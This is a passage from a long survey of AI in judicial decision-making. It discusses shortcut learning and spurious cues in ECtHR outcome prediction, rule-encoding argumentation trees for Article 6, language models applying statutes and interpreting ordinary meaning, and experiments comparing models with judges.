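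The composition of the data mattered more than the amount. Networks trained on 2,400 applicants who each failed one condition did better on the age and distance tests than networks trained on 50,000 who failed several. When Steging and colleagues removed the noise and the other four conditions, the networks learned age and distance almost perfectly from either kind of data. The networks were therefore capable of learning both conditions, but they could do well on the original data largely without doing so.

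High accuracy can hide an error even with the better data. In 1993, networks trained on applicants who failed only one condition were right about 98 percent of the time on such applicants, but they treated women as pensioners from about age 45 and men from about age 50.

Steging and colleagues found a similar gap with a real rule, two articles of the Dutch civil code that determine when someone who commits a wrongful act must repair the damage. They reduced the articles to five conditions on ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on about a third of these cases were right 98 to 99 percent of the time on ordinary test cases. One of the conditions is that the act can be imputed to the person, meaning that they are answerable for it. In cases that failed only this condition, the largest network still predicted 87.5 percent of the time that the person had to repair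 the damage.

The same thing could happen with late appeals. Suppose that applicants without a good reason have usually also waited for months and harmed the other side. A model could refuse nearly all of them based on the length of the delay and the harm, without learning that the reason matters. It would be highly accurate on these cases but could misjudge an applicant who filed two days late, harmed nobody and gave no reason.

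Bench-Capon's networks had an easier task than a model trained on a court's archive, because one fixed rule determined every label. Knowing that rule also made the remedy easier, since building a set of cases that each fail exactly one condition requires knowing the conditions.

### Traces of how the Court drafts

Real judgments pose a further problem because their wording reflects how the court put the document together. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on the facts sections of about 11,000 cases. The simplest of their four tasks was to predict whether the Court had found any violation.

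The word "represented" appeared in 68 percent of the training cases without a violation and in 17 percent of those with one. When the researchers inserted it into the facts of a case that had ended in a violation, trained networks changed their prediction to "no violation".

Mentions of a lawyer were linked to "no violation" because of how the dataset was built, not because having a lawyer hurts an applicant. About 2,600 of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation" were actually inadmissible applications, whose facts section almost always opens with a standard sentence on the applicant's name, nationality and legal representative. In admissible cases the Court puts these details in the procedure section, which the dataset left out. Paragraph numbers also distinguished the two groups, because a facts section that follows a procedure section does not begin at paragraph 1. One network's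 macro F1 score fell from 81 to 51 out of 100 when the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases.

The networks could also draw on the length of the text and the identity of the respondent state, the government the applicant complained about. Facts sections averaged 55 sentences in cases with a violation and 35 in the others, and the mix of states differed between the two groups. Neither is a legal ground for a decision, but the state is less clearly a distractor than the word "represented", because some problems, such as prison overcrowding, recur in particular countries. A model that relies on the country's name may be using it as a proxy for a genuine ground of complaint, but it will then also favour prisoners in that country whose cells are large enough.

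To find more distractors, the researchers trained very small decision trees, which predict the outcome using at most three yes-or-no tests, each checking whether a word appears. They deleted the words the trees used, trained new trees and repeated the process. One of the team, an expert on the Court, then sorted the words into relevant and spurious ones. A word was relevant if a lawyer could use it on its own in legal reasoning. "Lawyer", "national" and "summarised" were classed as spurious. So was "religious", because restrictions on religion can come up under several articles and the word doesn't indicate what any of them requires.

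Nobody can simply delete the length of a text, and a country leaves many traces besides its name. The researchers therefore used adversarial training. One part of their network, the feature extractor, turns the text into a list of numbers, from which another part predicts the outcome. They added further parts, called discriminators, which try to work out the state, the length and the presence of the spurious words from the same list. Training makes each discriminator as good at this as possible, while it adjusts the feature extractor to minimise

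outcome error − λ₁ × state error − λ₂ × length error − λ₃ × word error

The minus signs favour a list that makes the outcome easy to predict and the distractors hard to recover. Each λ sets the weight of one distractor.

The researchers then checked whether the corrected networks relied on the passages that an expert considered relevant. If the expert had marked ten paragraphs of a case, the researchers compared them with the ten that had most influenced the network and counted the matches. For predictions of which articles the Court had found violated, they had expert markings for 50 cases. Paragraphs chosen at random agreed with the expert 37 percent of the time. The ordinary network reached 40 percent and the fully corrected network 46 percent, with little change in how well it predicted outcomes.

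The ordinary network was hardly better than chance at finding the relevant passages, and the corrected one still missed more than half of them. A perfect score may be unattainable, since nobody had measured how much two experts would agree, and methods for tracing a network's attention to a passage are uncertain.

Newer work on the UK Employment Tribunal suggests that the way a case is written up can give models strong clues to the result, but that models can also predict well without those clues. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained models on short summaries of 33,158 claims, such as claims of unfair dismissal. A language model picked out 200 of the 5,000 three-word phrases in the data as likely to reveal the result, for example "respondents failed to". A classifier that used only those 200 phrases predicted results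 better than law PhD students specialising in employment law who had read the same summaries. But a classifier trained without the 200 phrases did almost as well as one trained on all 5,000.

That is reassuring only if the 200 phrases include most of the clues. On a sample of 30 phrases, the language model agreed with a law professor 53 percent of the time about which ones revealed the result, so the data may still contain many clues.

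### Complaints that fail

Because the Court usually finds a violation, a model can also predict outcomes well by recognising what a case is about. In the data Santosh and colleagues used for individual articles, a model that answered "violation" to every Article 6 complaint would be right 85 percent of the time without assessing whether any trial was fair.

In *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022) tested models on both successful and rejected complaints. Given only the facts of a case, a model had to name either the articles that the Court found violated or those that the applicant had invoked without success. The best standard models had an F1 score of 75 out of 100 for violations but 10 for rejected complaints, where random guessing scored 11.

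A shortage of examples does not explain the gap. For Articles 8 and 13, the data contained more complaints that the Court had rejected than successful ones, yet the models still did worse on the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that the models have difficulty distinguishing precedents. Applicants build their complaints on precedents in their favour, so a court that rejects a complaint often has to explain why the new case differs from those precedents.

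One example is *Wetjen and Others v. Germany*. Religious parents had caned their children, the authorities placed the children in foster care, and the parents complained under Article 8 about interference with their family life. An earlier case, *Shuruk v. Switzerland*, also involved religion, alleged violence and state intervention in a family, and the Court had found a violation. But the mother in *Shuruk* was resisting the removal of her child to a father whom she accused of violence, whereas the German authorities had stepped in to protect children from their parents. The Court found no violation in *Wetjen*, but the best standard models predicted the wrong outcome.

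The researchers more than doubled the score for rejected complaints, to 24, with a model that makes two predictions. It estimates how likely the applicant is to rely on an article, and how likely the Court is to find a violation if so, and combines them:

p(rejected) = p(relied on) × [1 − p(violation if relied on)]

They did not conclude that this model understood the law better. The model benefits because the articles an applicant will rely on are easy to predict from the facts. This is a serious weakness in a tool for judges, who need the most help with complaints that resemble successful ones but should fail.

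### Which past cases drive a prediction

Lawyers who want to know why a court reached a result look at the cases it cited. In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) similarly looked for the past cases that most affected a trained model's prediction. The direct way to find them is to remove each training case in turn, retrain the model and see how its prediction changes. With 8,344 training cases, this would mean retraining the model thousands of times.

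Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They calculate what would happen to the model's error on a new case z′ if a past case z counted for slightly more in training:

influence(z, z′) = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ is the model's error on a case, and ∇ℓ is how that error responds to small changes in the model's parameters. H is the curvature of the training error, which determines how far the parameters move when z gains weight. The score has a large magnitude if the past case moves the parameters in a direction that strongly affects the model's error on the new one.

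Valvoda and Cotterell calculated this score for each training case paired with each of 913 test cases. They compared the scores with two sets of precedents. The narrow set contained the cases the Court had cited in its judgment, and the broad set contained earlier cases in which applicants had relied on the same articles. Within each set, they separated precedents with the same outcome as the test case from those the Court had distinguished. They measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

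The highest correlation, 0.18, came from the broad set, for earlier cases in which the Court had found the same violations as in the new one. For precedents the Court had cited, the highest was 0.013. For distinguished precedents, the correlation never exceeded 0.02, and for some models it was slightly negative.

The correlation for cited cases is low partly because there were so few of them. Only 2,012 of the 7.6 million pairings involved a cited precedent with the same violations, so even a model that ranked all of these above every other pairing would reach a correlation of only about 0.03. The observed value of 0.013 implies that these precedents were, on average, about 73 percent of the way up the ranking, compared with 50 percent by chance, so the models did give cited cases extra weight. But a judge who asked for the cases behind a prediction would typically have to go through some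 2,000 others before reaching one the Court had cited.

A higher F1 score did not mean closer agreement with the Court's use of precedent. Of the four models, the one with the highest F1 (0.68) had an overall correlation of 0.085, while the one with the lowest (0.64) had a correlation of 0.137. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that good predictions do not guarantee good use of precedent.

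Citations are an imperfect standard for such a comparison. Santosh, Elganayni and colleagues (2024) point out in *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction on European Court of Human Rights* that a judgment's drafter may cite a case out of familiarity and cannot cite every relevant one. They built a predictor that retrieves similar earlier cases and uses their outcomes. Its macro F1 for violations of individual articles rose from 64 to 69, with the largest gains on articles that had few cases. The predictor used the facts and outcomes of the earlier cases but none of the Court's reasoning, so it became better at mirroring past outcomes rather than at following precedent.

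### The facts and the arguments of a precedent

Lawyers have long disagreed about which part of a precedent binds later courts. One view, associated with the British Lord Chancellor Lord Halsbury, is that the judge's reasoning does. The legal scholar Arthur Goodhart objected that many judgments contain little or no reasoning, and held that the facts and the outcome together make the law.

Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *What About the Precedent*, turned this dispute into an experiment on the European Court of Human Rights. They trained one language model to predict which articles the Court had found violated from the facts of the new case alone. A second model also received the facts and outcomes of the precedents cited in the judgment, and a third received the precedents' arguments and outcomes instead. The value of each addition is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty:

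information from precedents = uncertainty given the new facts − uncertainty given the new facts and the precedents

The researchers measured uncertainty in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. A fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats, or one bit. Given only the new case's facts, the model's uncertainty about the outcome was 2.99 nats. Adding the precedents' facts lowered it by 0.18 nats, to 2.81, and adding their arguments instead lowered it by 0.31, to 2.68. The paper's abstract gives 0.38 for the arguments, but its detailed results support 0.31. The arguments typically raised the probability that the model assigned to the correct outcome by about 36 percent, and the facts by about 20 percent.

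This counts against the idea that facts alone drive the Court, which Aletras and colleagues' realist reading of their 2016 results had encouraged. If the reasoning played no part in the decisions, it should not have improved the predictions, and the same inference applies to Engel and colleagues' experiment. The model that received the old facts also received the outcomes of those cases, so the arguments did not help merely by revealing how the cases ended.

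The evidence does not yet show that legal reasons decide cases. The arguments discuss particular articles of the Convention, which the facts sections never mention. Since the model had to name the articles violated, part of the advantage may have come from learning which ones were in dispute. The precedents were also the ones the Court cited in its judgment, so neither model was forecasting. Both models read only the first 512 tokens, or word fragments, of the material from precedents.

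The pattern also varied between articles. Arguments were more informative on torture, fair trials and private life, while facts were more informative on the right to life and on freedom of assembly. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on comparing facts where they have not developed a clear legal test. Each article had too few cases to rule out chance.

A study of legal search supports the same conclusion. Santosh, Haddad and Grabmair (2024), in *ECtHR-PCR*, collected 15,729 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and tested how well three search programs could find the precedents a judgment cites, given only the facts of the new case. All three did better when they searched the legal reasoning in older judgments than when they searched the facts. A keyword search placed 62 percent of the cited cases among its first 1,000 results when it used the reasoning, and 53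 percent when it used the facts.

The researchers' explanation is that the law section of a judgment repeats the facts the Court considered important, so searching it is partly a search of better-selected facts. This is as consistent with Goodhart's view as with Halsbury's. On either view, an assistant trained only on facts and outcomes lacks the part of each old case that explains why its facts mattered.

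### Whose practice a mirror copies

These studies treat the Court as a single decision-maker. If judges differ, a model trained on all their decisions may not match any of them. *The Judge Variable*, a 2025 study by the French legal scholar Guillaume Zambrano, tests for such differences in 18,937 appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. The French civil code lists considerations for these cases, including the child's wishes and each parent's capacities, but does not weight them or favour any arrangement.

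Zambrano used a language model to extract the features of each case, then trained models to predict the outcomes. He trained thirteen specialist models, each on the rulings of one presiding judge, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. The best specialist reached an F1 of 92.85 percent, compared with 82.63 percent for the general model, and the specialists' patterns did not carry over to other judges. If the facts and the law settled the outcome whoever was presiding, the general model should have done at least as well as the specialists, since it had far more data.

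The gap probably overstates the influence of the individual judge. The best of the thirteen specialist models will have done well partly by luck, especially as each was tested on only about 60 to 165 rulings. Courts also rule separately on each child in a family, so unless the split between training and test data kept families together, a model may have been trained on one child's ruling and tested on a sibling's. Eleven of the thirteen judges sat in one city throughout, so their models could have learned about local families or the habits of the local court. Judges' surnames raised a similar problem at the European Court of Human Rights.

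A closer comparison is between two judges who sat in Lyon in partly overlapping years. One ruled that the child should live with the mother 75 percent of the time and the other 65 percent, though they may have heard different kinds of cases.

Even a large difference between judges would not show that any of them had departed from doctrine, since two judges can weigh a child's wishes differently and both apply the code correctly. Zambrano chose custody because the law gives judges so much discretion, so the result is weak evidence about fields with firmer rules.

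But anyone who builds a mirroring assistant for such a field has to decide whose practice it should copy. If it learns from the judge's own past rulings, it can help her stay consistent, but it will also present her own habits as advice. Training it this way might also be illegal in France, where reusing judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their professional practices is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Zambrano replaced the names with pseudonyms and kept the real ones separate from the outcomes.

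If the assistant learns from every judge's rulings, its advice will be an average of the judges' views, weighted by how many cases each has heard. The thirteen judges with specialist models made 37 percent of the rulings in the study, so their preferences would weigh heavily in the advice other judges received. But the civil code gives a judge's view no extra weight for having heard more cases.

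## Systems that apply legal rules as written

An assistant that applies legal doctrine works from the law itself, so it does not have to copy past rulings. For decades, programmers built such assistants by translating legal texts into code by hand, as one team did with the British Nationality Act in 1986. Today a user can also paste the rule into a language model's prompt. Either way, the assistant has to go through much the same steps as a judge.

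### From a rule to a result

Law schools teach students to analyse a case in four parts: the issue, the rule, its application to the facts, and the conclusion. Linna and Linna (2025) use these four parts in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* to set out what a court would need from an AI system. They expect the rule and its application to cause the most trouble.

An assistant may have to make several decisions to find the rule that applies. Suppose the legislature shortened the time for appeals from forty days to thirty last spring, and a separate statute gives tenants facing eviction only fourteen. The assistant must use the version of the general rule that was in force at the relevant time. If the applicant is a tenant facing eviction, the special fourteen-day rule displaces the general one. A constitution or treaty that guarantees more time overrides both.

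The assistant then breaks the rule into conditions and compares each one with the facts. For appeals, the conditions are the thirty-day limit and, if the applicant missed it, the three-factor test. A judge has to decide the case even if the evidence does not settle a fact, such as whether a hospital certificate is genuine, so the burden of proof determines which side loses the point. Linna and Linna doubt that language models can do this reliably, because the models tend to be overconfident and may accept a fact that they should report as unproven.

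Finally, the assistant gives its result and explains it by listing the conditions it checked and the facts that met or failed them. A judge who disagrees can then see which step to reject.

### A decision tree for fair trials

Bench-Capon, who invented the hospital benefit, also helped build systems that apply rules directly. In *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) turned Article 6 of the European Convention into a tree of statements. They based the tree on the European Court of Human Rights' guides to the article and did not train it on past outcomes.

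The tree is an abstract dialectical framework, in which each statement has its own acceptance condition. The condition for a statement s is a function that takes the values of the statements directly below s and returns a value for s. At the bottom are questions for the user, such as whether the applicant had access to a court. The program first checks that the applicant is a victim with an admissible complaint, and then works through the rest of the tree, part of which looks like this:

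| Statement | Accepted if |
|---|---|
| There was no violation | The case was fair and public, the applicant was presumed innocent, and the applicant had the minimum rights of a defendant |
| The case was fair and public | It took a reasonable time, the court was independent and impartial, the rules on publicity were met, the two sides were on an equal footing, the applicant had access to a court, and the law was certain |
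| It took a reasonable time | The length was reasonable and the government caused no unreasonable delay |
| The law was certain | The highest court's findings were binding, or there was good reason to reopen the case; and there was no unresolved conflict in the case law |
| There was an unresolved conflict | Courts had long disagreed deeply, and nobody had used the available tools to overcome this |

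One of the test cases was *Marguš v. Croatia*. Marguš, a former soldier convicted of war crimes, complained that the same judge had sat in two sets of proceedings against him and that the court had removed him from the room during closing arguments. The input for the case lists 30 of the tree's 35 bottom-level factors as present, including that the court was impartial and that the case took a reasonable time. The other five concern complications, such as an attempt to escape trial. The 30 factors meet the first four conditions in the table. They do not meet the fifth, an unresolved conflict that makes the law uncertain, because they include no deep disagreement between courts. The program therefore reports no violation, as the Court did. It also prints a sentence for each statement it evaluates.

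A single missing factor can reverse the result. Without the finding that the government caused no unreasonable delay, the "reasonable time" condition fails, so the case was not fair and public, and the program reports a violation. The program should have reported a violation in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, but it didn't because the researchers had entered that finding by mistake. They could trace the error because the program shows every step.

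*Karanović* was the only error in 40 tests, which gives the reported accuracy of 97 percent. One case appears in both test sets, so the tests covered 39 different cases. Collenette and colleagues compare their result with the 84 percent that Aletras and colleagues reached on Article 6, but the two programs had very different tasks. Aletras and colleagues' classifier received raw text. For the tree, researchers read each finished judgment and entered the factors themselves, so the Court had already settled most of the difficult questions. The result shows that the tree combines the Court's findings much as the Court does, but the tests did not measure whether it could have reached those findings itself.

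Someone still has to translate the law correctly, and exceptions are easy to get wrong. Article 6 lets a court close a hearing, for example to protect a child, but requires it to pronounce the judgment publicly. The published condition accepts a closed hearing only if the court also kept the judgment private. A court that closed a hearing and then pronounced its judgment publicly, as the article requires, would therefore fail the test. But any lawyer who reads the condition can find the mistake, and correcting it affects no other condition.

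The same property makes the encoded rules easy to update when the law changes. Collenette and colleagues built a second tree for admissibility, with questions about whether the applicant complained within six months of the final national decision. The limit has been four months since 2022, so the few questions that mention it need rewording. A model trained on outcomes can't be updated until there are new cases to train it on. When the researchers checked the JURI SAYS website in July 2022, its predictions had been right only 55.9 percent of the time over the previous year, which they attributed partly to changes in the law.

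### Who answers the questions

Medvedeva and McBride object that the tree leaves the real decision to its user. Only a judge can authoritatively say whether a trial took a reasonable time or a court was impartial, so the program cannot predict an outcome until someone has supplied part of it. The dispute in *Marguš* was largely about whether a judge who had sat in the earlier proceedings could be impartial, and the program received the answer as an input.

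Collenette and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that a judge or court official has to write a description of the case for any system, and that answering the tree's questions takes no more expertise than drafting the statement of facts that a classifier reads. They add that the questions help to organise the work. This is a fair reply about effort, but answering the questions can require a legal conclusion, such as that the hearing took a reasonable time, whereas a statement of facts can simply report that it took six years.

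The objection matters less if the user is a judge, who has the authority to answer the tree's questions. The tree can then make sure that the judge skips no condition and that the result follows from the answers. It doesn't help the judge decide on those answers, as Collenette and colleagues acknowledge of their Article 6 model.

One remedy is to divide the hard questions into easier ones. Atkinson, Collenette and Bench-Capon accepted that an earlier version of their system demanded considerable knowledge of the Convention, so with an expert's help they added intermediate levels with questions suited to the intended user. This works well for admissibility, where many questions concern signatures, dates and documents. Most of the 14 lawyers who tried the later web version thought its explanations justified its conclusions, although one wanted references to the leading cases.

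Another remedy is to have machine learning supply the answers. In *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon had people mark up judgments according to a similar model, so that a system could learn to identify the factors. The tree would still combine the factors by rule. But a system that learns from past judgments what counts as a reasonable time mirrors past practice on the questions that the rule leaves open.

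### Language models with the rule in the prompt

A language model can work from ordinary text and carry out every step of applying a rule. The user supplies the provision and the facts, and asks the model to go through the conditions and explain its answer. If the user does not know which provision applies, retrieval software can search a legal database and add the most relevant passages to the prompt. Linna and Linna warn that this software usually looks for similar wording, and that two similarly worded cases can differ on the point that matters in law.

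The best current models almost always follow a definition they have been given. *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, a paper from November 2026, tested this on 1,244 general questions whose prompts gave familiar words new meanings. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning 99.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95 percent, while the cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 63 percent of the time.

Missing definitions are a bigger problem. Contracts often give a word a narrower meaning than usual, and GPT-5.6-terra tended to assume the usual meaning when the definition was absent. Its estimated error rate was 13.2 percent across 6,529 questions about contracts. After a vote among several answers, 65 percent of the initial errors on redefined common words remained. A retrieval system that finds the right section of a statute but leaves out its definitions could cause the same kind of mistake.

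Leading models also made errors when researchers gave them the full legislation, according to *Confidently Wrong* (2026). The paper attributes these errors to the way the rules fit together, particularly where one exception depends on another. The tree for Article 6 handles such chains of exceptions mechanically once someone has encoded them.

Exceptions are also hard to apply when the facts only hint at them. Suppose a rule excuses delay caused by illness, and an applicant writes only that the nurses kept her phone in a locker for ten days. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested a similar problem with written rules for customer support. In 36 cases, the customer described the exceptional situation indirectly. Depending on the model, 43 to 92 percent of verdicts followed the literal reading. Most models gave consistent answers when asked again, so the differences were mainly between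 models. Asking for reasons before the verdict reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

A court that adopted one of these models would also be choosing how literally to read its rules, although these were not legal cases. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that general-purpose models did relatively well on two benchmarks of statutory law, while specialised legal models built on older systems did worse. Even the general-purpose models may be weaker on tasks that need precise legal knowledge.

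In some designs, a language model extracts the facts and hand-written code applies the rule to them. The code prevents mistakes in combining the rule's conditions, but the model still has to determine whether each one is met.

### Where the text runs out

The text of a rule does not always settle whether its conditions are met. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers a car, but lawyers can argue about a bicycle or an ambulance. Hart called this feature of general language open texture. Every general term has clear cases, but drafters cannot foresee all the others. Hart thought judges must make a choice in unclear cases, while Ronald Dworkin held that legal principles can still supply the right answer.

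Further definitions only postpone the need for interpretation. The UK's Theft Act 1968 defines theft as dishonestly appropriating another's property with the intention of permanently depriving them of it, and then defines each of those phrases in turn. Collenette and colleagues point out that these definitions also contain words that need interpreting, and that courts must interpret whatever the statute leaves undefined.

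Precedents can narrow the uncertainty about how a rule applies. In a US trade secrets case, the court had to decide whether a competitor could readily work out how a product was made. More than 2,000 hours of work had not produced a fully functional copy, so the court held that the information was not readily ascertainable. An AI assistant can apply that decision to a case involving 3,000 hours of such work, but the decision does not settle a case involving 400 hours.

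Legislators sometimes leave a term open on purpose. Words such as "reasonable", "fair" and "unconscionable" let a court respond to circumstances that no list could cover. Linna and Linna think that neither better retrieval nor a finer division into steps can solve the problem these words pose for AI systems, because no source defines them for every context.

A symbolic system can represent a standard with numbers, but somebody has to choose them. For late appeals, a programmer might rate each factor from 0 to 1 and admit the appeal if this score is above zero:

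score = w₁ × reason − w₂ × delay − w₃ × harm

In the example of the ninety-day delay with an excellent reason and moderate harm, the reason might be rated 0.9, the delay 0.8 and the harm 0.5. If all the weights are 1, the score is −0.4 and the assistant advises refusal. If the reason counts double, the score is 0.5 and it advises the judge to admit the appeal. The provision gives no basis for choosing between these sets of weights, and a programmer who estimated the weights from past decisions would be building a mirroring assistant.

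Proportionality raises the same difficulty in human rights law. Under Article 10 of the Convention, a state may restrict expression only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society", so the Court must weigh the restriction against its purpose. A tree could include the question "Was the restriction proportionate?", but that is often exactly what the parties dispute. Collenette and colleagues concentrated on admissibility partly because it is much easier to describe precisely than the merits.

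The meaning of a text may also change while its words stay the same. In *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978), which concerned a boy sentenced to be birched, the European Court of Human Rights called the Convention "a living instrument" that must be interpreted in light of present-day conditions. An assistant that applied the Convention as its drafters understood it in 1950 would therefore misapply the Court's doctrine. But a judge who asks for a present-day reading needs some view of which social changes are relevant.

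Models can agree with each other even where the rules leave room for disagreement. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three human examiners and 26 language models graded the same Thai bar exam answers. All 29 agreed where the grading rules settled the matter. Where the rules were silent, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings. The models overwhelmingly adopted the majority's reading, and none, including the most capable, reproduced the dissenting examiner's. A judge who got the same answer from several models could easily conclude that the law was clear when experts disagree about it.

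### Asking a model what words mean

Many US judges start from a text's ordinary meaning, which is roughly what its words would convey to a reasonable reader. Textualists, who give this meaning priority over the legislature's purposes, usually look for it in dictionaries and databases of real usage. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, proposed adding language models to these tools.

The case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy. In a separate opinion, Newsom suggested that models could help because they learn from an enormous range of everyday writing and anyone can use them. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom asked three models what "physically restrained" means. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and his sentence would be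 longer if the cashier had been physically restrained. The models consistently described restraint as involving tangible force, which matched the dictionaries and Newsom's view that pointing the gun did not count. Newsom insisted that no judge should apply a model's definition mechanically.

Other judges have asked models about facts as well as words. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals used a model to test whether it is common knowledge that shutting a dog in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat harms it. The same paper warns that models often give an unqualified answer to a contested question. Depending on the prompt, a model might answer confidently that installing a trampoline is landscaping or that it is not.

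*Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the wording of a question changes a model's answer. The study gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways, keeping the facts and the policy the same. One version asked whether the policy covered the loss, "yes or no", another reversed the options to "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the loss was covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model answered at least once that the loss was covered and at least once that it was not.

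Some of the nine versions were confusing, such as the one that asked whether the model disagreed that the person was not covered. But even without the four versions that caused most of the trouble, the answers were unanimous only about a third of the time. The researchers also had answers from about 30 people per dispute, and GPT-4 came closest to matching these human answers. Given the plain yes-or-no question and a cut-off fitted to the human answers, it matched the majority 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always answering "covered".

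Most of these models were small or old, and none was a reasoning model, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a leading model of 2026 would change its answer. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports initial results in which state-of-the-art models were less sensitive than smaller ones to how a question was framed. Their answers correlated to some degree with people's, but they still sometimes gave an implausible answer when they had to choose between yes and no. Purushothama and colleagues also cite Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who found that commercial models with a reasoning step sometimes gave different answers about which party should win a case, even when the prompt was identical.

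Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that even a perfectly stable model would not settle a word's ordinary meaning. They are willing to assume that models could predict fairly accurately how people would answer a survey about a word. But textualists themselves describe ordinary meaning as how a hypothetical reasonable reader would understand the word, so someone still has to decide what is reasonable and which context that reader would consider.

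They illustrate this with *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the US Supreme Court decided whether a 1964 ban on discrimination "because of" sex protects gay and transgender employees. Justices Gorsuch and Alito both read the statute as textualists. Gorsuch reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men is treating him differently because of his sex. Alito objected that hardly anyone in 1964 would have understood the words that way. The two justices disagreed about whether social attitudes in 1964 were part of the relevant context, a question no survey or model could settle.

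Pruss and Allen also object to letting public opinion decide cases. A judge who decided a case by poll would remove personal bias from the decision, as would one who tossed a coin, but neither would be doing a judge's job. Pruss and Allen would accept a model's answer as flawed evidence of what "vehicle" means, but never as the answer to whether a parent with a pushchair broke the rule.

Pruss and Allen's argument about objectivity draws on the legal scholars Andrew Coan and Harry Surden, who hold that AI moves a judge's subjective choices elsewhere without removing them. Someone has to frame the prompt, and the framing can decide the case. They concede that judges would be more consistent if they all had to use one model and one prompt. But the choices would lie with whoever wrote the prompt and the engineers who selected the training data and designed the model.

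This applies to hand-written rules too, since Collenette and colleagues had to decide what each condition of Article 6 required. But they published the conditions, so a lawyer can find the error about closed hearings. Nobody can look up why one language model reads an exception literally and another does not. Moving a choice from the judge to a designer may therefore be acceptable if the parties can see and challenge it, which they seldom can with a commercial language model.

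A model's reading of a contract is easier to check, because the parties sometimes wrote down the answer. For *Generative Gap Filling* (August 2026), Arbel and Hoffman hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest. Ordinary people chose correctly about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Practising lawyers were right 59 percent of the time, and language models 88 percent. When the researchers altered other terms to favour one party, the models' predictions shifted accordingly, so the models were using the text.

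The models also used their knowledge of what contracts usually contain. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one third from the specific language. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60 percent of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual, which was still better than every group of human readers. These results mean that a model reading a contract is partly mirroring other contracts, and is least reliable for parties who deliberately departed from the usual terms.

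Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts treat such predictions as "ordinary, contestable evidence", which the other side could challenge by showing that a different model or prompt gives a different answer. The parties could name a model in the contract, just as they already choose which country's law will apply, to prevent either side from shopping for a favourable one once a dispute arises. The proposal does not cover gaps that the parties left because they could not agree, since there is no shared intention to recover. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that their method might eventually help with statutes, but hiding a word that a legislature wrote would test only whether a model can restore it, not whether "vehicle" includes an ambulance.

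## Experiments comparing language models with judges

A judgment seldom shows everything that influenced the judge. An experiment can isolate one influence by giving many judges the same case and randomly varying one feature, such as the defendant's likeability. If likeable defendants win more often, by a margin too large to be chance, their likeability must be the cause. Researchers ran two such experiments on US federal judges and later gave the same cases to language models.

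### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial chamber had convicted the defendant of aiding and abetting war crimes. The tribunal's statute makes aiding and abetting a crime but does not define it. The judges received the briefs, an agreed statement of facts, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier decision of the appeals chamber. They had to uphold or reverse the conviction and give brief reasons.

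The researchers varied the earlier decision and the defendant. One version of the earlier decision supported the conviction because it rejected at length the definition of aiding and abetting that the defence relied on. The other used a definition that would have cleared the defendant, but without discussing it at length or needing it to reach its result. The defendant was either a regretful, conciliatory Croat or a hateful Serb nationalist. These traits might affect a sentence, but they have no bearing on whether someone committed the crime.

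The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. If that means percentage points, the gap is about seven of the 15 or 16 judges who saw each defendant. Law professors who answered a survey had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's character.

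Because of this mismatch, an assistant trained on the reasons judges give in court records will learn a great deal about precedent and nothing about the effect of disliking the defendant. It could learn that effect if it were trained on outcomes, but only if the case descriptions included the defendant's character.

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 31 federal judges with 91 students at elite US law schools. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy but not with the law, while the reverse was true of the students. The two groups also differed in how they read the documents and in the kinds of reasons they wrote.

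### The same appeal in seven countries

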